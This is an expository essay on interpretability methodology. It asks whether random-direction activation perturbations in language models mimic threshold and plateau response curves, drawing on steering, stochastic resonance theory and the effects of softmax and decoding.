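# Can random-direction perturbations mimic threshold and plateau signatures in language models?

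## The inference from curve shape to mechanism

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and researchers can change these numbers while the model runs. In a common experiment, they pick one direction in the space of these numbers, push the model along it by growing amounts, and plot the effect against the size of the push. Sometimes the plot stays flat at first, climbs steeply, then flattens again. This shape looks like a switch, which suggests that training built a mechanism for a purpose. Whether that inference is sound depends largely on a simple comparison with pushes of the same sizes in random directions, which stand for nothing in particular.

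### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token position is called an activation.

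Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (feed-forward) block. The attention block brings in information from the current and earlier token positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In modern models, both blocks receive a copy of the activation normalised to a standard size. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components across layers and positions. Experimenters like to intervene there because whatever they add at layer 10, for example, becomes part of the input to everything downstream.

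After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ gets probability exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The model then picks either the most likely token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

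### Making a perturbation and reading its effect

The simplest perturbation adds a vector to an activation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write this as **h** → **h** + α**v**, where **h** is the activation, **v** the direction and α the strength. The direction is often a steering vector, the mean activation on prompts that express some concept minus the mean on prompts that do not. The dose is the size of the added vector. Values of α are hard to compare across models or layers because activations differ in length. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) therefore scales **v** to length one and measures the dose in multiples of the median activation length at that layer. At strength 4, for example, the added vector is four times as long as the median activation.

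The alternative is to turn the activation without lengthening it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use the formula

**a**(θ) = cos θ · **a** + sin θ · ‖**a**‖ · **d**⊥ / ‖**d**⊥‖

where **a** is the unperturbed activation (the base activation), ‖**a**‖ its length, and **d**⊥ the part of the chosen direction at right angles to **a**. The dose is now the angle θ. Some methods for controlling behaviour work the same way: *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane.

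Addition generally changes both the angle and the length of an activation, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) treats the two as separate parts of an intervention. If the added direction is at right angles to a base activation of typical length, adding it at strength 1 turns the activation by 45° and makes it 1.41 times as long. Going from strength 3 to strength 4 turns it by only about 4° more. A claim about curve shape therefore has to specify the dose axis, because the same data can climb gently when plotted against angle but rise early and then stay nearly flat when plotted against strength.

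Experimenters then need to measure the effect. They can compare activations at a late layer with and without the push, using either the straight-line distance or the angle between them. They can also compare the two output distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), where *p* is the probabilities from one run and *q* those from the other. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows without limit as they become more different. A third option is to have the model generate text and count how often a behaviour appears. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, sample 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and have a second language model judge whether the target concept is present.

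Distance and KL divergence measure how much something changed, but not what changed. A behaviour rate measures one particular change and misses any shift in the probabilities too small to show up in the sampled text.

### One curve, described

Suppose an experimenter rotates an activation and records the KL divergence of the output. In this invented example, the divergence stays below 0.04 up to 30°, rises mostly between 35° and 45°, and stays close to 3 from 50° onward. The flat stretch at the start is the initial plateau, and the one at the end is saturation. The blog post *activation plateaus where and how they emerge* calls the steep part between two plateaus a boundary, and compares such curves with others that are nearly straight.

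A standard way to put numbers on the shape is to fit a logistic curve,

*f*(*x*) = *y*min + (*y*max − *y*min) / (1 + exp(−β(*x* − *x*₀)))

in which *x*₀ is the dose at half the range (pharmacologists call it the EC50) and β is the steepness. The curve covers the middle 80% of its range within a dose interval of about 4.4/β. In the invented example *x*₀ is 40° and β is 0.44 per degree, which gives the 10° climb.

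In this literature, "threshold" can mean either the dose at which the response starts to change quickly, which is a property of the curve, or the dose at which the response crosses a level that the analyst picked. Stefan Heimersheim, in a 2024 post on perturbing GPT-2, used a KL divergence of 0.5 as the level, which the invented curve crosses at about 36°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a "plateau-breaking angle", where the level is half of the smaller maximum reached by the two directions being compared. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the level is an average score of 30 out of 100 from a judge model. Such levels are useful for comparing directions, but a threshold in this second sense is not evidence of a switch, because a straight line would cross the level too.

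### The graded-response criterion

The rule that infers a mechanism from the shape of a response curve has no settled name. "Graded-response criterion" is a convenient shorthand for it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Pushing the model along direction **v** produces a curve with an initial plateau, a threshold and saturation.
2. Only a dedicated mechanism produces such a curve.
3. So the model contains a dedicated mechanism for whatever **v** represents.

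A dedicated mechanism here means a part of the network that training shaped to handle that content and that has its own cut-off. The conclusion does not follow without the second line, a premise that authors seldom state.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) is unusually explicit in treating curve shape as a signature of mechanism. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, holds that a stimulus becomes available to the whole brain in an all-or-none event called ignition, and that the probability of ignition follows a steep logistic curve in stimulus strength. Rahbar fits the same kind of curve to language models, plotting the accuracy of a simple classifier applied to the activations against depth in the network. A high value of the steepness parameter β counts as ignition-like, and a low value as gradual build-up. The formula is the same in both settings, but the claim that the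 cause is also the same needs a separate argument, since logistic curves arise in many systems that have no workspace.

Heimersheim links plateaus to a different mechanism, error correction. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and that these features interfere slightly with one another. A network that computes this way should need to suppress the interference, so small perturbations should have little effect, which would produce a plateau. Heimersheim warns, however, that ["There may just be trivial explanations"](Stefan Heimersheim) for such results.

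Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give two rival explanations for plateaus. The network might have learned a general robustness, with broad basins around ordinary activations, or some process might map slightly abnormal activations back towards normal ones without regard to individual features. The curve shape could also have a more mundane cause. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive an S-shaped curve for the probability of a concept in a simplified model that consists of a linear map and a softmax, neither of which has a cut-off.

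Looser versions of the criterion do not require a plateau. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) counts a curve as a positive response when the rank correlation between dose and effect, over ten doses, is at least 0.95. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a rising straight line and a steep S-curve both score 1. The rule can therefore show that a stronger push has a larger effect, but it cannot detect a threshold. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has the model always emit its most likely token, so any difference between outputs comes only from the strength of the push. This is good evidence that the push caused the change, but a random vector added under the same conditions would pass the same test.

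Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the gap in general terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If the output varies with α, an experimenter can control the output through **v**. This does not show that **v** corresponds to a variable the model uses in its own computation, or that no other direction would work equally well.

Pooling items with different thresholds can also make the shape of a curve misleading. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examines tests of whether responses vary smoothly or fall into two states. At an intermediate dose, some items have passed their thresholds and others have not, so the responses split into a high group and a low group. A two-state description then fits them better than a smooth curve with one shared threshold, even though every item responds smoothly. In simulations with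 the widest spread of thresholds, the unadapted test wrongly indicated two states 651 times in 1,000.

The hidden premise need not be strictly true for a curve to count as evidence. By Bayes' rule, seeing the curve multiplies the odds in favour of a mechanism by

P(curve | mechanism) / P(curve | no mechanism)

How strongly a curve's shape supports a mechanism depends on how often the same shape appears without that mechanism. Suppose the curve appears 90% of the time when the mechanism is present. If it appears 10% of the time when the mechanism is absent, observing it multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by nine. If it appears 80% of the time when the mechanism is absent, those odds rise by only an eighth, which hardly justifies the experiment. Random-direction perturbations are the obvious way to estimate how often the curve appears without the mechanism.

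### What a random direction can match

A random direction serves as a null control, a comparison run that keeps everything except the feature claimed to matter. The experimenter holds the prompt, layer, token position and length of the push fixed and changes only where the push points. The usual recipe draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result, which makes all directions equally likely. (Other recipes copy the natural spread of real activations, and the choice turns out to matter.)

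A random direction barely overlaps with the concept direction. In *d* dimensions the overlap is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.036 when *d* is 768. A random push would need to be roughly 28 times as long as a push along the concept direction to move the activation equally far along that direction. So when a random push of equal length has a similar effect, accidental overlap is a poor explanation.

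"Similar" can mean several things, however. Take a steering vector for joy whose curve rises at 40°.

*Shape mimicry* occurs when random directions also produce a plateau, a steep rise and saturation, at whatever dose. This defeats the argument from shape alone, because meaningless directions produce the same shape. The random curves might rise at 70°, for example. The joy curve rises much earlier than that, so the model could still be unusually sensitive to joy.

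*Dose-matched mimicry* occurs when the random curves rise and level off at the same doses as the joy curve. In that case, the claim that the model is especially sensitive to the joy direction also fails, at least for that readout. Testing for it requires vectors of equal length or rotations through equal angles, because unequal doses can make either direction look more potent.

*Outcome mimicry* concerns what the model does as a result of the perturbation. A random push and the joy vector may produce the same KL divergence at every angle, even if the joy vector yields cheerful prose and the random push yields a string of punctuation marks. Only a readout that identifies the outcome can distinguish them. Some outcomes are also much easier to mimic than others. Almost any damage will stop a model from answering a sum correctly, but very few changes will make it write about joy. The doses don't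 have to match, so a random direction that produces the same behaviour only at twice the strength might still be an outcome mimic.

### Two explanations of a match

If random directions reproduce the curve, it may come from general features of the network rather than a dedicated mechanism. Normalisation, the softmax and the stacking of many nonlinear layers all act on a perturbation in any direction. Alternatively, a dedicated mechanism may exist that responds to many directions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) considers such a mechanism, a detector that "would respond to any sufficiently large deviation in the residual stream". Random directions would activate it, and their curves would show its threshold.

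Error correction is another broad mechanism. According to Heimersheim's post, a random push adds a little noise to many features, and the network suppresses it. If this is right, plateaus should appear along random directions. A match in shape would therefore count against a dedicated joy mechanism but not against error correction.

Both explanations imply the same curves for random directions, so testing more random directions cannot settle which is right. The experimenter has to change the network instead. If a broad mechanism produces the curve, disabling the right component should flatten or straighten it for random and meaningful directions alike, and a network that never learned the mechanism should not show it. If the curve comes from the architecture and the readout, it should still appear in both cases.

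## Theory of noise in systems with thresholds

Physicists have studied random disturbances in systems with thresholds since the early 1980s. Their best-known finding is stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a system pass on a weak signal. This finding doesn't directly describe steering experiments in language models, although a random direction resembles noise and a plateau suggests a threshold. Stochastic resonance requires noise that keeps changing, while a steering experiment adds one fixed vector. As changing noise gets stronger, its benefit rises and then falls, whereas a fixed random vector can produce a plateau followed by a steep rise, even in a network with no detector for that direction.

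### From ice ages to a general effect

Over the last 700,000 years, the Earth has moved between glacial and interglacial climates roughly every 100,000 years. The shape of its orbit varies with the same period, but this changes the incoming sunlight by only about 0.1%. Benzi, Parisi and colleagues (1982), in *Stochastic resonance in climatic change*, tested whether such a small change could set the timing of the ice ages. Their model is a single equation for global temperature, with two stable climates 10 K apart. The orbital variation alone moved the temperature by at most 1 K around one of these climates. Noise alone, representing short-term fluctuations in the atmosphere and oceans, made the temperature jump between the two climates at irregular times. With both, the temperature jumped in step with the orbit, as long as the variance of the noise was between 0.14 and 0.22 K² per year.

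The orbital variation changes the height of the barrier between the two climates. The average wait for a random jump depends exponentially on that height divided by the strength of the noise, so a small change in the barrier greatly changes the odds of a jump. In *Stochastic resonance*, Benzi (2010) calculates that in a simplified version of the model, holding the weak push constant makes one climate about 30 times as likely as the other. Noise that is too weak almost never causes a jump, while noise that is too strong causes jumps regardless of the orbit. Benzi traces the effect's name to a meeting in March 1980, where the climate scientist John Imbrie asked whether it was like a resonance and Benzi replied that it was a kind of stochastic resonance.

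*Stochastic resonance*, a 1998 review by Gammaitoni, Hänggi and colleagues, lists three ingredients for the effect: a barrier or threshold, a weak signal, and a source of noise. In systems with two stable states, the best noise level makes the average wait between random jumps about half the signal's period. In the mid-1990s, researchers found a similar benefit from noise in threshold detectors, which can be as simple as a device that detects whether its input is above a set level.

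Such a device has no rhythm of its own to match to the signal, so some physicists objected to the word "resonance". McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, favour a broad definition that covers any system whose output represents its input better with some noise than with none. The usual evidence is an inverted U: a plot of transmission quality against noise level with a single peak above zero. (They also note that researchers still dispute whether the effect explains the ice ages.)

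### A single detector

Suppose a detector fires when its input reaches a cut-off of 1. The input is a signal of either 0 or 0.5, plus Gaussian noise drawn anew for each trial with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Without noise the detector never fires, so its output carries no information about the signal. With noise, it fires with probability Q(1/*s*) when the signal is 0 and Q(0.5/*s*) when the signal is 0.5, where Q(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The gap between these probabilities measures how much the firing depends on the signal.

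| Noise *s* | Fires, signal 0 | Fires, signal 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| 0.74 | 0.088 | 0.250 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.401 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.460 | 0.039 |

The difference is the chance that the noise falls between 0.5 and 1, because only then does the signal change the outcome. Weak noise rarely reaches 0.5, and strong noise usually falls either far above the interval or below it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best noise level, *s*² = 0.75/(2 ln 2), or *s* ≈ 0.74. The best *s* is higher for weaker signals, at 0.90 for a signal of 0.2 and 0.55 for a signal of 0.8.

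Both firing probabilities rise steadily towards 50% as the noise grows, and the inverted U appears only in the difference between them. An experimenter who holds the signal fixed and plots how often the detector fires against noise level will therefore see no peak.

*Statistical analysis of stochastic resonance with ergodic diffusion noise* (Iacus, 2001) analyses a closely related example in which the noise varies continuously over time. The observer must decide which of two constant signals is present, when both are too weak to reach the cut-off. The probability of a wrong decision has a minimum at an intermediate noise level.

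The benefit depends on the signal being weak. If the signal were 1.5 instead of 0.5, a noiseless detector would get every trial right, and noise could only make it worse. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would also allow perfect detection of the original signal without noise. For this reason, critics have described stochastic resonance as a remedy for a badly placed cut-off. McDonnell and Abbott accept that the effect depends on some part of the system being suboptimal, but argue that evolution and engineers often cannot reach the optimum. They also describe an exception, in which many detectors receive the same signal, each with its own noise. Noise can then help even if the signal is above the cut-off, because identical detectors without noise would all give the same answer.

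Drawing new noise on each trial also matters. At *s* = 0.74, the detector fires about 25 times in 100 trials with the signal and about 9 times without it, so counting the firings makes the two cases easy to distinguish. If every trial reused the same noise value, 100 trials would give no more information than one, and that value would have only a 16% chance of falling in the useful interval.

An inverted U shows that a system is nonlinear, since noise cannot improve transmission through a linear one. It does not show that the system has a hard threshold, because, as McDonnell and Abbott point out, the effect can occur without one. In a 1993 experiment, researchers applied a signal and noise to the mechanoreceptors of crayfish and observed stochastic resonance. McDonnell and Abbott think this shows that the cells are nonlinear, but not that crayfish make use of noise. Similarly, an inverted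 U in an artificial network with added noise would show that the network is nonlinear, but not that it has a hard threshold or makes use of noise.

### Noise benefits in neural networks

Ludwig (2019) looked for stochastic resonance in a small recurrent network with 20 hidden units. The network learned to recognise images of handwritten digits and to put blank images in an eleventh, "no signal" class. Its accuracy on normal images was around 95%. Ludwig then reduced the contrast, for example to a fifth of its original level, until the network usually classified digits as blank. Adding noise to the faint images recovered part of the lost accuracy, but too much noise reduced it again. Fainter digits needed more noise, as in the single-detector example. The reported accuracy curves are averages over five separately trained networks.

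The benefit disappeared when Ludwig removed the "no signal" class, although the hidden units kept their ReLU functions, which output zero for any negative input. The threshold that mattered was therefore the boundary the task had created between "blank" and "digit". Networks without the extra class also classified faint digits better. The noise could only brighten pixels, and Ludwig reports no comparison with an even grey of the same average brightness, so some of the gain may come from the brightening and not from the randomness.

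Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, added noise to a network's weights instead of its input. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of image, such as sevens and nines, then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. This reduced accuracy on the harder pairs to roughly chance, but accuracy improved when they added random noise to the weights before taking their signs. The gain appeared when the noise was about as large as the typical spread of the weights, and far larger noise brought accuracy back to near chance. The accuracy curves summarise 100 random initialisations.

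Jankowski and colleagues compare this to stochastic resonance, but the resemblance is fairly loose. Taking the sign of each weight gives the smallest weights as much influence as the largest, and noise mostly flips the signs of the small ones. Accuracy also rose to a peak when the researchers flipped those signs deliberately, so the improvement came from changing the small weights, and random noise was one way to do that.

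A third result looks like stochastic resonance but has a different cause. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained recurrent networks with noise added to the input of each unit's activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's input into its output. Networks of 100 units trained to compute a sine made the smallest errors when the test noise roughly matched the training noise, and removing the noise made them worse. Similar optima appeared in maze navigation, a set of six cognitive tasks, tracking a moving position, and an ordinary feedforward network, though in some of these the best noise level was well below the training level. Networks trained with noise added after the activation function did best with no noise during testing.

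A ReLU cuts off negative noise but lets positive noise through. If a unit's input averages zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, its output averages 0.04 instead of zero. During training the network learns to compensate for such shifts, and without the noise it overcorrects. Eckstein and Srinivasan call this overfitting to the training noise. In stochastic resonance, noise makes up for a poorly tuned system, and retuning could remove the need for it. Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks, by contrast, need noise because training tuned them to it. A noise optimum in a trained network could therefore reflect its training conditions, with no weak signal involved.

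No published work appears to demonstrate stochastic resonance in the activations of a language model. Jankowski and colleagues come closest. They applied their weight tests to six layers of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label names in text. In the main text, they compare how robust the layers are and report no peak at intermediate noise.

### One fixed direction, swept in size

Harikrishnan and Nagaraj (2021), in *When Noise Meets Chaos*, give a checklist for stochastic resonance: a signal that carries information, noise added to it, a nonlinear system, and a measure of how well the output reflects the input. In their demonstration, they added noise to a wave with a maximum of 0.2, sent it into a system with a threshold of 0.5, and correlated the output with the original wave. The correlation was −0.36 at a noise level of 0.001, 0.97 at 0.033, and zero at 0.95.

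A typical random-direction sweep has a nonlinear system but no weak signal to detect and no fresh noise, because the prompt and the direction stay the same from run to run. The vertical axis measures how much the output changes, not how well it tracks a signal.

With no signal, the single detector's input is one fixed random number multiplied by the dose. If the number is 0.8, the detector fires at every dose above 1.25 and at none below it. If the number is −0.8, it never fires. As the dose grows, each fixed draw therefore produces either one upward step or a flat line, not an inverted U.

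To test a language model properly for stochastic resonance, an experimenter could place a barely detectable cue in half of the prompts, draw a new random vector for every run, and measure how accurately the model reports the cue at each vector length. A peak in accuracy at an intermediate length would be evidence of stochastic resonance.

### Random directions and one detector

The relevant theory for an ordinary sweep is the geometry of random vectors in high dimensions. The calculations below illustrate it with invented detectors and do not model any real network.

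Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a detector fires when a push's component along the detector's direction reaches 1. A push in exactly that direction sets off the detector at norm 1. For a random push of norm *r*, the component is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation *r*/√4,096, or *r*/64. At norm 64 the standard deviation is 1, so 15.9% of random directions set off the detector. The share rises to 30.9% at norm 128 and approaches 50% as the norm grows. It can't exceed 50% because half of all directions point away from the detector, and a longer push in those directions moves the activation further from the threshold.

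Each random direction that triggers the detector does so at a single norm, but that norm varies widely between directions. A tenth of these directions have crossed the threshold by norm 39, half by norm 95, and nine-tenths by about norm 510. Each direction's curve is a step or a flat line, but the average over directions rises slowly, so plotting only the average would hide the steps.

In a system with one narrow detector, random directions mimic a meaningful direction poorly. Half of them have no effect at any perturbation size, and the rest take effect only at far larger, unpredictable sizes.

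### Random directions and many detectors

A real network has many units that could react. Suppose there are 10,000 detectors like the one above, pointing in different directions. This is about the number of units in the MLP block of a single layer in a model of this width. If they respond roughly independently, the chance that a random push sets off at least one is

1 − (1 − Q(64/*r*))^10,000

| Norm of random push | One given detector fires | At least one of 10,000 fires | Average number firing |
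|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | 0.00003% | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.003% | 27% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.07% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 32 | 2.3% | about 100% | 228 |
| 64 | 15.9% | about 100% | 1,587 |

The probability that at least one detector responds rises from near zero to near one as the norm grows by just over 50%. Half of random directions have set off a detector by norm 16.8, and 80% first do so between norms 15.0 and 18.3. Nearly every random direction therefore produces a plateau and then a first response at a similar norm, because the largest of 10,000 random overlaps varies little from one direction to the next, even though any single overlap varies a great deal.

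Increasing the number of detectors a hundredfold lowers the collective threshold by only about a quarter. Half of random directions have crossed by norm 20.0 with 1,000 detectors, and by norm 14.7 with 100,000.

In this illustration, the second premise of the graded-response criterion is false, because a push along **v** can produce a plateau and a sharp threshold even though no detector is dedicated to **v**. The curve depends on the cut-offs of detectors for other things.

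Random pushes mimic only the shape of threshold and plateau signatures, though. A push aimed at a particular detector sets it off at norm 1, while a typical random push needs a norm of about 17 to set off any detector. The random push first sets off whichever detector lies closest to its direction, and two random pushes will almost never start with the same one.

The spread of thresholds across random directions could help identify what produced them. With one narrow detector, thresholds vary widely, and if **v** triggers the detector at some norm, −**v** will not trigger it at any norm. With many detectors, **v** and −**v** trigger different detectors at similar norms. A detector that responds to the overall size of any deviation would fire at the same norm in every direction. The predictions are this distinct only because the example is so simple, but an experimenter can check them by reversing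 the sign of each random vector.

### Assumptions behind the sharp threshold

The calculation assumes that the detectors are nearly independent. Randomly chosen directions in 4,096 dimensions are close enough to independent because they overlap by only about 1/64, even though 10,000 of them cannot all be at right angles to one another. Real units may form clusters that respond to similar things. A tight cluster behaves more like a single detector, so clustering raises the collective threshold and makes it less sharp.

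A more serious assumption is that every detector starts at the same distance from its cut-off. In a real network, the unperturbed activation already brings some units close to firing. Suppose the remaining distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the average is still 1. A random perturbation of norm 1 then triggers about 31 detectors, and half of all random directions trigger at least one by norm 0.02, so the initial plateau almost disappears. The flat stretch in the table therefore depends on a margin between ordinary activations and the nearest cut-off. The error-correction hypothesis would explain why a network might learn such a margin, but random geometry does not produce one.

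Later layers could restore the plateau. If the next stage reacts only once 100 detectors are firing, the few that fire early have no effect. With the evenly spread distances, a random push makes 100 detectors fire at a norm of about 3.2. With equal distances, about 80% of random directions reach that count between norms 26.9 and 28.1, a narrower range than for the first detector. The count varies little between directions because it sums over thousands of detectors, each with a small, nearly independent chance of firing.

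The detectors in the example also switch fully on at their cut-off, whereas a ReLU unit's output grows gradually from zero. A ReLU unit just past its cut-off contributes almost nothing, so the response starts more gently.

The argument for a plateau is weaker than the argument for a threshold. The chance that at least one detector fires levels off by norm 20 because a probability cannot exceed 1. The number firing keeps growing, from 7 at norm 20 to 1,587 at norm 64, and approaches 5,000 only at far larger norms. A readout that sums all the detectors would therefore show no plateau just after the threshold. If a real model's response levels off there, another part of the computation must be limiting it, such as the normalisation before each block or the softmax at the output.

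## Curve shapes produced by softmax, normalisation and decoding

Any measurement of a model's output comes after the final normalisation and the softmax, and often after a decoding rule has picked tokens and a judge has scored the text. Each of these stages can bend a response curve, whatever the direction of the perturbation.

### A three-token example

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 0 and 0. Each unit of dose lowers A's logit by 0.1, raises B's by 0.3 and leaves C's unchanged. These rates are the tokens' slopes. No part of this system has a cut-off. The last two columns of the table assume that the model draws five tokens independently from the same distribution.

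| Dose | A | B | C | Most likely token | All five are B | At least one is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | A | 0.00001 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A and B tie | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 | B | 0.43 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.002 | B | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The log-odds of B against A (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference between their logits, which is −2 + 0.4 × dose. Plotted against dose, the log-odds form a straight line, which the softmax converts into an S-shaped probability curve.

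With these starting logits the curve begins partway up the S, but a stronger initial preference for A produces the full S. If A's logit starts at 6 instead of 2, B's probability is 0.2% at dose 0, 1.8% at 5, 12% at 10, 50% at 15, 88% at 20 and 98% at 25. This curve has an initial plateau, a threshold and saturation. The plateau reflects only how strongly the model favoured A before the push.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, steered it towards a persona such as a narcissist, and measured the probabilities of Yes and No. Within a limited range of steering strengths, the log-odds of the persona's answer changed linearly with strength, so its probability followed an S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues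 interpret the log-odds as the model's belief in the persona. Their four-parameter formula, which also accounts for the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the log-odds change linearly but weaker evidence about belief, because if the logits are linear, any direction that moves the Yes and No logits at different rates produces the same curve.

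*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) evaluates steering by changes in probability because logit differences are not proportional to those changes. Probabilities are the better guide to what a model will do, but the log-odds of two tokens are more useful for assessing claims about thresholds, since a bend that remains in the log-odds cannot come from the softmax.

### Decoding and scoring

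Greedy decoding, which always emits the most likely token, turns B's smooth rise into a jump at dose 5. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the smooth curve, apart from random error. Every logit is divided by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 keeps A and B tied at dose 5 but makes their log-odds change twice as fast with dose.

Sampling can also create an apparent plateau. Taimeskhanov and colleagues score 384 sampled texts at each dose. A behaviour that occurs with 0.1% probability in each text has a 68% chance of appearing in none of the 384. Its probability could therefore rise a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, while the measured rate stayed close to zero.

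Averaging over prompts can smooth out real jumps, just as averaging over random directions did with the single detector. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) steered a model between short-term and long-term answers to two-option questions. With greedy decoding, the answer to each question can only switch from one option to the other, yet the share of long-term answers was similar when they repeated the experiment with five samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.8.

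The rule used to score a whole text can raise or lower the threshold. In the three-token example, if a text passes only when all five of its tokens are B, the pass rate is at most 2% up to dose 5 and reaches 98% at dose 20. If a single B is enough, the same token probabilities give a pass rate of 43% at dose 0 and 95% at dose 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a lenient rule, under which their judge model accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense.

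Cut-offs also complicate the debate over emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a score that improves smoothly with model size jumps at the pass mark when a benchmark reports it as pass or fail. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted apparent jumps with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. Switching to a continuous measure is a real test, though, because some jumps survive it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous error score, and models trained from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters.

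A cut-off can also hide a change. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for various roles to make Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user's stated opinion). They recorded both the log-odds of the agreeing answer and the share of questions on which the model preferred it. The judge vector lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.70 and the share by 4.4 percentage points. The sceptic vector lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.82 and the share by 18.1 points. The share changes only when the log-odds on some question cross zero, so shifts that stop short of zero leave it unchanged.

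### The linear case in general

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what happens with any number of tokens. Their simplified model assigns each context (the text so far) a freely chosen vector **h**, and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to get the logits. It has no layers after the push and no normalisation. The vocabulary splits into non-overlapping concepts of equal size, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another concept. They assume perfect training, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. The steering vector **v** is the usual difference of means between contexts of the target concept and an equal number of other contexts.

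Adding α**v** changes the logit of token *z* by α*M*(*z*), ignoring a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. *M*(*z*) is the average log-probability of *z* in the target contexts minus its average in the others. It corresponds to the slopes in the three-token example. If *p*₀(*z*) is the probability before steering, the probability afterwards is

*p*α(*z*) = *p*₀(*z*) exp(α*M*(*z*)) / Σ *p*₀(*z*′) exp(α*M*(*z*′))

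This probability changes at the rate *p*α(*z*) × (*M*(*z*) − *M̄*), where *M̄* is the average slope weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability while its slope is above the average. The average rises with the dose, because probability keeps moving to tokens with larger slopes, and it eventually exceeds every slope except the largest.

The result is Theorem 3.3, in which most tokens have a bump: their probability rises to a single peak and then falls. Only the tokens with the largest slope rise throughout, and only those with the smallest slope fall throughout. Token C has a slight bump in the three-token example. Its probability rises from 0.107 to 0.113 at dose 2.25, as A declines, and then falls as B takes over. This is an inverted U in a system without noise. (The peak can also lie at a negative dose, in which case a positive push only lowers the token's probability.)

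Theorem 3.6 concerns the total probability *F* of a set of tokens, such as all the words for a concept. It changes at the rate

d*F*/dα = *F*(1 − *F*)(*M̄*in − *M̄*out)

where *M̄*in and *M̄*out are the average slopes inside and outside the set. If the gap between them were constant, *F* would follow an exact logistic curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the general solution with the function tanh, a logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

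*F*(α) = ½ [1 + tanh((*r* + ν(α))/2)]

Here *r* is the log-odds of the set before steering and ν(α) is the gap added up from dose 0 to α. The derivation holds for any set of tokens and any direction, as long as *M* stands for the slopes that direction produces.

The tanh form alone rules out very little, since any probability between 0 and 1 is a logistic function of its own log-odds. The informative constraints are on ν(α), which cannot change faster than the difference between the largest and smallest slopes and approaches a straight line at large doses.

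### Where difference-of-means vectors are special

In the simplified model, a difference-of-means vector gives every token of the target concept a positive slope and every other token a slope of zero or less. The average slope is therefore always higher inside the target set than outside it, so the probability of the target concept rises at every dose. For the same reason, target tokens peak later than the others.

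A random direction has no such link to a concept chosen in advance. The total probability of words for joy might rise, fall, or rise and then fall. In the simplified model, a concept whose tokens have neither the largest nor the smallest slope ends at probability zero for large pushes in either direction. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula gives zero.)

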